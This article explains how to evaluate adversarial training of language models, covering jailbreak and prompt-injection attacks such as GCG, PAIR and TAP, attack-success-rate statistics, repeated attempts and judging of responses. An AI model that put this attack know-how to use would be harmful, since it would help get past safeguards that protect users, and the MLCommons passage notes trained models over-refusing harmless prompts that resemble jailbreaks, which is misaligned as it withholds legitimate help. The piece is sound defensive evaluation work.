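# How to measure whether adversarial training has made a language model more robust

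## What the evaluation has to show

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to attack. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. The method comes from image recognition, where an imperceptible change to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Developers now apply it to large language models, which are the programs behind chatbots and software agents and produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

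To show whether adversarial training worked, an evaluation has to compare the same model before and after it. The comparison is easy to get wrong. A model can learn to resist the particular attacks in its training data but remain vulnerable to reworded versions of them, and its score can improve because the tester changed a setting between the two runs.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaks as text inputs that get past a model's safeguards and make it generate harmful content. The attacker is the user, who starts with a request, such as help building a phishing website. If the model refuses, the attacker disguises the request, puts it in a story or adds text that disrupts the refusal.

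In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or the output of a software tool, and the model follows them instead of the user's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked private data, altered or deleted files, and unauthorised emails as the typical damage. Testers therefore often check whether an agent carried out the planted action, whereas for a jailbreak they have to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful.

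### How adversarial training works

In the basic form of adversarial training, developers attack the current model with a batch of harmful requests and label the responses in which it complied. They update the model's weights so that the same attacked inputs lead to a refusal or another safe answer. Then they attack the updated model, which may have new weak points, and repeat the process.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark and a version of this loop called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each of 500 rounds, it draws eight of them, spends five steps of an automated search making each more effective against the current model, and then updates the weights to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The training also includes some ordinary instruction-following data to keep the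 model useful. Every 50 rounds, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool for variety. It skips the labelling step, so every prompt from the search goes into training, whether or not it would have succeeded.

The objective behind all such loops is older. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

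- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. The pair comes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over them.
- $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$.

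The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The minimum outside represents the training, which finds weights that keep the loss small even under that change. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, the model is guaranteed to resist every permitted attack, but not attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$. In practice, training only approaches this guarantee. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

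Language models need a different loss, because there are countless harmful replies and no single correct one. *MIXAT* (2025) gives this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid \hat x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s\mid \hat x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat x=\arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)}\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x')$$

$P_\theta(a\mid b)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $a$ to input $b$. The plain harmful request is $x$, and $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of altered versions the attack can produce. The attack picks the version $\hat x$ that makes the harmful reply $\hat y$ most likely. Minimising the first term makes that reply less likely, minimising the second makes a safe reply $y_s$ more likely, and minimising the third preserves good answers $v$ to ordinary prompts $u$.

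An evaluator should look most closely at $\mathcal{N}(x)$, the set of allowed changes to an input $x$. For images, this set has a natural limit. Turning a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog isn't an attack, so researchers cap the change to each pixel, for instance at 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues argue that text has no such cap, because a harmful reply is harmful whatever input produced it. Training covers a particular set of rewritings, and an attacker can use others.

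### Where the training attacks come from

Computing training attacks once, on the starting model, takes the least compute, but the attacks then don't adapt as training changes the model. *MIXAT* tests the effect of this directly. Its method normally computes attacks against the model as it trains, but one experiment generated every training attack on the starting model instead. The trained models were then tested with several attacks. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% with the normal method to 25% with fixed training attacks on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B. (The paper's main results give 15% where its text has 12.5%.) The test used only 40 requests, so the Zephyr figures amount to about five requests against ten. The Llama gap is less likely to be due to chance.

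Recomputing attacks during training keeps them from going stale but takes far more compute. GCG, the suffix search R2D2 uses, takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one attack prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps improving a pool of prompts instead of starting from scratch with each batch. Even so, a training run took Mazeika and colleagues 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

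A third approach trains on small changes to the numbers inside the model instead of on attack text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts those numbers, within a small radius, in whatever direction makes the harmful reply more likely. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to the numbers in the model's inner layers. Because the numbers are continuous, gradients can be used to find these shifts quickly. *MIXAT* reports that a CAT run on Zephyr-7B takes under seven hours on two A100s. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), training on embedding attacks considerably improves resistance to text attacks with orders of magnitude less computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning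 Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical account of CAT and proves a bound on how robustness generalises.

Most nudged embeddings correspond to no text anyone could type, so an evaluation has to show that resistance to them carries over to real prompts. It carries over better against some attacks than others. In the *MIXAT* tests, the released CAT version of Zephyr cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 85% to 5% of requests, but PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language, still succeeded on 42.5%.

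### The attacks used for testing

A handful of attacks recur throughout this literature. The descriptions below follow Mazeika and colleagues.

| Attack | What it does | What it needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | Searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, so that the model becomes likely to open with a compliant phrase | The weights, to compute gradients; a variant reuses suffixes found on other models |
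| PAIR | A second language model writes a prompt, sees the reply and refines the prompt | Replies to its queries |
| TAP | Refines prompts as PAIR does, following several branches arranged as a tree | Replies to its queries |
| PAP | A language model paraphrases the request using set persuasion strategies | Nothing in advance |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Places the request inside templates that people have circulated online | Nothing in advance |

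Testers usually add the plain request with no attack applied, as a baseline.

Which attacks are relevant depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Without one, "more robust" has no definite meaning. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only send inputs; one kind sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and the other sees only the finished text. A usable threat model for a chat service might describe a user who wants detailed help with any of 200 listed crimes, sees only the replies, can write anything in the user's message but cannot change the developer's instructions, and will send at most 100 messages per crime. This user could not run GCG on the model's own weights, but someone who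 has downloaded an open model could.

### Attack success rate

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. For $N$ requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(r_i,q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $r_i$ is the model's response after the attack has altered that request, and $J$ is the judge, a person, rule or model that returns 1 if the response counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it does not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleads, since the rate counts the attacker's goals and not the individual attacks.

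For example, an evaluation might use 200 requests, with one attacked prompt and one response for each. If the judge marks 130 responses from the starting model as successes and 26 from the trained model, the ASR falls from 65% to 13%. That is a drop of 52 percentage points, or four fifths. The write-up should give both rates, because a fall from 5% to 1% is also a drop of four fifths. The attacker gets one try per request in this example, and more tries can only raise the rate.

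Chouldechova and colleagues compare such results to those of a clinical trial, which researchers run to learn about patients beyond those enrolled. Similarly, the developer wants to know the probability of success over all the requests and conditions in the threat model. The ASR, here 26 successful responses out of 200, is an estimate of that probability.

### Three claims of rising strength

A fall from 65% to 13% means very different things depending on the attack behind it.

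The weakest claim is that the trained model resists the attacks it trained on. R2D2, which trained on GCG attacks, easily meets this standard. It was trained from the base version of Mistral 7B, so its natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers made from the same base, though Zephyr is not strictly R2D2's starting model. In the HarmBench results, GCG succeeded on 69.5% of requests against Zephyr and 5.5% against R2D2. Protection can also extend to some other attacks in the same family. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports theoretical and practical evidence from earlier work that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer suffixes.

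A stronger claim is that the model resists other existing attacks. R2D2's results here are mixed. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks, which training never used, fell from 66.0% to 13.6%, but PAIR's fell only from 58.8% to 48.0% and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the small gains to how little these attacks resemble GCG. A long list of test attacks can hide this problem if most of them work the same way. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* tests six attacks, four of which work by adding suffixes.

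The strongest claim is that the model resists an attacker who adapts to it. The claims above can all be tested with a fixed attacker, whose prompts or method stay the same whatever the defence. An adaptive attacker studies or queries the trained model and changes method accordingly. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way and got success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One of the defences was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the success rate rose to 96% when the attacker could search for prompts that worked on it.

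That result means that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that adaptive attacks will fail. It does not rule out every kind of adversarial training. The three trained defences in the study (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) are classed there as training against existing attacks. In vision, according to the study, optimising attacks inside the training loop did produce meaningful robustness, within the space of attacks the loop covered. Even a good adaptive test can show only that a serious effort to break the model failed.

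### What must stay the same

Each of these claims rests on a difference between two scores, so anything else that differs between the two runs can be mistaken for robustness. Published results for R2D2 show how large this problem can be. *MIXAT* reports tests of the released R2D2 model and of Zephyr using attacks with the same names as those in HarmBench. PAIR succeeded 97.5% of the time against Zephyr and 7.5% against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 85% and 15% of the time. By these figures, R2D2 is highly robust to both attacks, but HarmBench found that it barely reduced their success. *MIXAT* used 40 requests and left out those for copyrighted text, but that cannot fully explain the disagreement, because PAIR still succeeded against R2D2 57.5% of the time on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which also exclude copyright. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how each team ran the attacks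 and scored the responses, so comparing one model's score from *MIXAT* with the other model's score from HarmBench would be meaningless.

So the tester runs both models and holds the following constant.

- The requests, which should also be absent from training. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 harmful behaviours for testing and forbids tuning on them. The requests must also be harmful: Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps in one published set.
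- The attack procedure, down to the helper models. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the commercial models inside some attacks for an open one, Mixtral 8x7B, and acknowledge that this can weaken the attacks. The same procedure will write different prompts when it runs against the trained model, and it should.
- The attack budget. GCG normally runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each; stopping at 100 steps for one of the models would favour that model.
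- The judge, including its instructions and its threshold for success.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. A line about safety added there can change the ASR with no change in the weights.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token) and the limit on response length. Under older judges that matched phrases, Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could move the ASR by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

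Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often don't make clear how they calculate attack success rate, and that a faulty comparison usually can't be fixed afterwards unless someone logged the experiment in fine detail. The tester should save every prompt, response, verdict and setting for both models from the first run.

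## How attempts are counted

In the example where the ASR fell from 65% to 13%, the attacker had one try at each request, but most real attackers can try again. Language models generate tokens partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may comply with the same prompt later, and the attacker can also change the prompt between tries. A published ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows how many tries the attacker had.

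### One attempt and k attempts

The one-shot ASR is the share of requests that succeed on a single attempt. The ASR at k is the share that succeed on at least one of k attempts. Some papers call this a "best-of-k" or "Top-1" rate, though Chouldechova and colleagues warn that authors use "Top-1" inconsistently.

Suppose that an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding on a particular request, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$. The attacker gets nothing only if all $k$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

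$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A request that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt will succeed within 10 attempts about 10% of the time, within 100 attempts 63% of the time, and within 392 attempts 98% of the time. When the chance per attempt, $p$, is small, the attacker needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding, which is 70 attempts at 1% and 700 at 0.1%. So if adversarial training cuts $p$ to a tenth on every request, the attacker can cancel the improvement by making ten times as many attempts.

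Requests differ in difficulty, so each of the $N$ requests in a test has its own probability $p_i$. The expected rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The one-shot ASR depends only on the average of the $p_i$, but the ASR at k also depends on how the $p_i$ vary across requests, so two models with the same average can have very different ASRs at k.

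### Why the average is not enough

In a hypothetical test of 200 requests, an attack on the starting model always succeeds on 60 requests and never on the other 140. Against the trained model, each attempt has a 3% chance of success, whatever the request.

| Attempts per request | ASR, starting model | ASR, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 12 | 30% | 31% |
| 50 | 30% | 78% |
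| 100 | 30% | 95% |

Judged on one attempt, adversarial training appears to have made the model 90% less vulnerable. But the trained model becomes more vulnerable than the starting model at the twelfth attempt, and at 100 attempts it is about three times as vulnerable.

Both results are correct, and the threat model determines which one matters. The chat user from the previous section wants help with 200 crimes and will send up to 100 messages about each. They get help with 60 crimes from the starting model and about 190 from the trained one, so training has made things worse, unless the developer reliably suspends an account after one harmful message, in which case it has made things better. The one-shot rate also matters when many people or programs each meet an attack once. If 10,000 agents each read one web page with a planted instruction, lowering the rate from 30% to 3% reduces the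 number of hijacked agents from about 3,000 to about 300.

The reversal comes from the shape of the formula. At 100 attempts, raising $p$ from zero to 3% adds 95 percentage points to a request's chance of success, while raising it from 3% all the way to 100% adds only five more. A small chance on many requests therefore adds far more to the ASR at k than a large chance on a few. For a given average $\bar p$, the ASR at k is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable and lowest when each request either always succeeds or never does. With independent attempts, it must lie in this range:

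$$\bar p \;\le\; \mathrm{ASR}_k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

A one-shot ASR of 3% is thus compatible with anything from 3% to 95% at 100 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They gave 100 harmful requests to two of Meta's open Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and drew 49 responses per request under each combination. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the ASR at 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. The average therefore barely changed, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

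Adversarial training might redistribute the chances in the same way, and a one-shot test would miss it. To find out, the tester can draw many responses per request from both models and compare the success rates request by request. If $c$ out of $n$ responses to a request succeeded, an unbiased estimate of its chance of success within $k$ attempts, for any $k$ up to $n$, is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

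The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no success. Averaging the estimate over requests gives the ASR at $k$.

Extrapolating beyond the $n$ attempts sampled is risky. A request that succeeds 3% of the time has a 74% chance of producing no successes in ten attempts. A tester who saw that result and estimated the success rate as zero would predict no successes in 100 attempts, but the chance of at least one is 95%. A claim about 100 attempts should rest on at least 100 responses per request.

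### Comparing rates that count attempts differently

Chouldechova and colleagues generalize this into the rule that two ASRs are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable. They liken the mistake to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

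In their main example, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat in 2023. GCG is the suffix search described earlier, and Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged but varies the sampling settings. The published success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, so changing the settings seemed far more effective than a compute-intensive search.

However, the two attacks had very different numbers of attempts. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each request, then generated one response using the final suffix. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. The GCG figure is therefore a one-shot ASR, while the Generation Exploitation figure is close to an ASR at 392 attempts, by which point even a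 request with a 1% chance per attempt almost always succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, by trying 392 of the 500 suffixes its search produces.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by running two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, with 50 requests. One attack, DeepInception, places the request inside a layered science-fiction story. The other, a rewriting attack, has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly.

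| Arrangement | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response per request) | 64% (five separate searches of up to five rounds each) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses per request) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Under the revised arrangement, the rewriting attack's successes fell from 32 of 50 requests to 8, while DeepInception's rose from 16 to 33, so rewriting went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 points behind. The comparison is closer to like-for-like because each attack now gets at most five candidate responses. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts, because the rewriting attack lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses. Each round of rewriting builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that equal numbers of responses don't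 mean equal computation, since the rewriting attack makes extra calls to the model. They ran the experiment once and do not claim statistical significance, but these changes are large for a test of 50 requests.

The same mistake is possible when comparing a model before and after training. Some attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so they use fewer attempts on a weak model than on a strong one. The comparison is still fair if both models have the same attempt limit and the tester reports the ASR at that limit. But if the tester divides successes by total attempts, the result is neither the one-shot ASR nor the ASR at k, because the attacker stops early on the easy requests and keeps failing on the hard ones.

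### The baseline without an attack

Comparing an attack's ASR with the baseline rate, the ASR for plain requests, shows how much of the attack's success is due to the attack itself. If a model answers 25% of harmful requests when asked directly, an attack with an ASR of 30% has added only five percentage points.

A high baseline can also be a sign that some requests aren't harmful, like the dating-app questions mentioned earlier. Those came from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Baseline rates on its 160 requests ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and from 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Training a model to refuse such requests would lower its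 ASR without making it safer.

A baseline of plain requests needs as many attempts as the attack it is compared with. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried each plain request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues put each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model and most of the others had stayed below 60%, so repeating the plain request was about as effective as the best jailbreak and more effective than most.

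There are three reasons to be cautious about the 83%. The two teams used different judges, a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and the original study found that nearly a third of these requests succeeded on the first plain attempt. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues avoids the last two problems. They sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. None of the 50 had succeeded in their main test, which used one response per request. With 100 responses per request, 50% succeeded according to a model that judged how specific and convincing each answer was, and about 42% did by an informal manual count. A cruder judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes.

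These results are compatible because trying each request only once can easily miss a low success rate. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, about half would succeed within 100 attempts, yet trying each of the 50 requests once would produce no successes about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare rather than impossible, but they leave this as a hypothesis, partly because some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

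They recommend running the plain requests twice, once with a single attempt and once with the same settings and number of responses as the attack. For adversarial training, the second run can also reveal whether the trained model resists a sophisticated attack but complies with a plain request when a user regenerates the response enough times.

### Scoring only the requests a model first refused

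Some evaluators drop the requests that a model answers without any attack and compute the ASR on the rest. This is sensible, because an attack can't break a refusal that never happened. But if they select requests separately for each model, the two models' rates cover different requests. In this invented example, the attack also succeeds on every request that the model answers without it.

| Out of 200 requests | Starting model | Trained model |
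|---|---|---|
| Model answers the plain request | 100 | 20 |
| Model refuses the plain request | 100 | 180 |
| Refused requests on which the attack succeeds | 20 | 60 |
| ASR among refused requests | 20% | 33% |
| ASR among all requests | 60% | 40% |

Training helped here, but the attack's success rate among refused requests went up. The trained model refuses 80 requests that the starting model answered without an attack, and the attack breaks 50 of these new refusals. On the 100 requests that both models refuse, the attack succeeds on 10 after training, down from 20 before.

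The tester can fix this by selecting requests using only the starting model and scoring both models on that list. In the example, the rate then falls from 20% to 10%. The tester should still report the rate for all requests, since the selected list leaves out the 80 requests where training made the most difference to an ordinary user. One refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again, so the selection should use several responses per request.

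The alternative is to keep every request and test it both plain and attacked. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use this paired design. MLCommons is an industry and academic body that runs shared benchmarks. The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. Each system receives the requests as written and then again after known jailbreak techniques have transformed them, and the same judges score both sets. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

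$$RG=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that don't break the benchmark's safety standard. Across eight open-weight systems and 11 attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The three smaller systems, with at most 31 billion parameters, had a mean increase of about 21 points.

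Each request serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between requests can't produce the gap. But three of the five larger systems had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may be robust, that they may have failed to understand the transformed requests, that the judges may have erred, or that the systems may have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Adversarial training could easily teach a model to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, and the model would then refuse harmless prompts of the same form too.

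The gap between the unsafe-response rates on plain and attacked requests is also a poor measure of training on its own. Suppose the starting model gives unsafe responses to 20% of plain requests and 60% of attacked ones, and the trained model to 2% and 42%. The gap is 40 points for both models, although the trained model is safer on both kinds of request, so a before-and-after comparison needs all four rates.

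### What developers publish

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that only Anthropic's showed how prompt injection success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

The best-known figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built it from attacks that people had devised in a public arena and that worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic reports coding results separately in the model's system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing, though some coverage presents the ART figures as coding results. The coding test used Shade, a Gray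 Swan tool that refines its attacks as it goes. When the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% within 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 no longer includes ART, because recent Claude models score too close to the maximum to be compared. ART's replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. It builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran, in which 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded.

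The last column of the table below shows $1-(1-p)^k$, which would be the success rate after $k$ attempts if every attempt on every target had the same chance $p$ of succeeding. For the Opus 5 coding and computer-use rows, the "one attempt" figure is the average over all 200 attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Published rate at k | Rate at k with equal, independent chances |
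|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, with thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, without thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 5, coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios | 67% |
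| Opus 5, computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 scenarios | 66% |

The published rate is below the equal-chance rate in every row, and the difference is widest at 100 or 200 attempts, most likely because some targets are much harder than others. The clearest example is the Opus 5 computer-use result, where about 15 of the attacker's 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

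The comparison is rough because the attempts aren't independent. When attacks in a fixed pool are similar, a target that stops one will probably stop the next, which lowers the success rate at k attempts. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, which should raise it. These figures can't separate such effects from differences between targets, but they do show that an estimate of the rate at 100 attempts calculated from a one-shot rate would have been badly wrong.

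In the newer card, Anthropic gives two counts for each adaptive test: the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number of scenarios with at least one success. A configuration can look safer by one count and less safe by the other. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer with extended thinking, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, in 7 of 14 scenarios. Without extended thinking, a smaller share of attempts succeeded (6.21%), but in more scenarios (9 of 14). In the coding test, Anthropic added probes, filters that inspect material before the model acts on it, to Claude Mythos 5. The share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 of 40. Chance could account for differences this small. Even so, someone who published only one count could report either an improvement or a setback from the same experiment, depending on which count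 they chose.

Anthropic also describes 200 attempts as a threat model that deliberately favours the attacker, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target and each failed attempt makes detection more likely. This is a good reason to publish results for low attempt counts as well as high ones.

OpenAI's figures are harder to place on this scale. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of the model. Sol is the weakest by this measure, but it is the strongest on the IPI benchmark with 15 attempts, where the success rates are 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The tests use different attacks and scenarios, so the way of counting may explain only part of the change in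 ranking.

*Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request was tried once and every non-refusal counts as a success, the one-shot attack success rate (ASR) fell from 41% to 8.5%. With ten independent attempts per request, the ASR for Astra could be as low as 8.5%, if the same few requests always succeed, or as high as 59%, if every request is equally likely to succeed on each attempt.

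## Deciding whether a response counts as a success

The range for GPT-6 Astra was calculated by counting every response other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, but many such responses aren't successes. A model under attack may produce garbled text, repeat the question, or write a confident answer that would help nobody commit a crime. The judge has to separate these responses from real help, and its mistakes make the ASR less accurate. The comparison between the starting model and the trained model would still be fairly reliable if the judge made the same mistakes on both. But adversarial training changes how a model writes, so the judge's mistakes may differ between the two.

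### Refusing and helping

Maple and colleagues score each response on two scales from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures how far it gives information that helps someone carry it out. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it gets 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a response that endorses a crime without usable instructions also counts as unsafe.

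Other teams use different thresholds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether jailbreaks could get help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Its labellers counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, actionable guidance towards the attacker's original goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, used a looser rule. Its labellers rated responses from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful, even if the instructions would not work in practice.

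The rule for counting a response as a success should depend on the threat model. Responses about weapons are dangerous when they give instructions that work, but hate speech and defamation are harmful in themselves, even when they contain no instructions.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which responses count as successes. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran five families of attack on seven open models. Attacks that disguise the request with ciphers or altered spelling succeeded 62.3% of the time if partly harmful responses counted as successes, and 7.1% of the time if only clearly harmful ones did.

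### Keywords, classifiers, language models and people

The earliest judges searched the response for refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. This method takes little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same response, but it counts nonsense as a success and misses harmful answers that contain an apology. Some researchers used toxicity filters instead, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can be toxic without answering the request and that harmful answers can be polite.

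Classifiers can be trained on labelled examples to judge whether a response counts as a success. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

A general-purpose language model can also judge responses if it is given instructions. The judge in JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, gives a single overall verdict. Other judges use a rubric, which breaks the decision into parts. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. Timm and colleagues made a rubric for every request, listing the harmful details that a full answer would contain. Their judge gives separate scores for compliance, relevance and the share of those details present, and all three must pass a threshold for the response to count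 as a success.

All of these methods are judged against human labels, but people are slow and they disagree. When nine reviewers labelled 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. This disagreement limits how closely any automated judge can match the labels.

### Graded scores

StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric judge, scores each response from 0 to 1. As Mu describes it, the judge gives a refusal 0. It rates any other response on how specific and how convincing it is, then combines the two ratings into the final score. A fluent but vague answer therefore scores lower than a detailed one.

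Graded scores can show changes that a yes-or-no verdict misses. Suppose an attack is tested on 200 requests. On 40 of them, the starting model gives answers that score 0.9, and the trained model gives answers that score 0.6. Every other response scores 0. With a success threshold of 0.5, the ASR is 20% for both models, but the mean score falls from 0.18 to 0.12 because the trained model's harmful answers are less useful.

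In a test of 200 requests, a mean score of 0.12 could come from 40 mediocre answers or 24 perfect ones, so it doesn't show that 12% of requests succeeded. The perfect answers would probably do more damage. The tester should report the mean, the distribution of scores, and the share of responses that score above a threshold fixed in advance.

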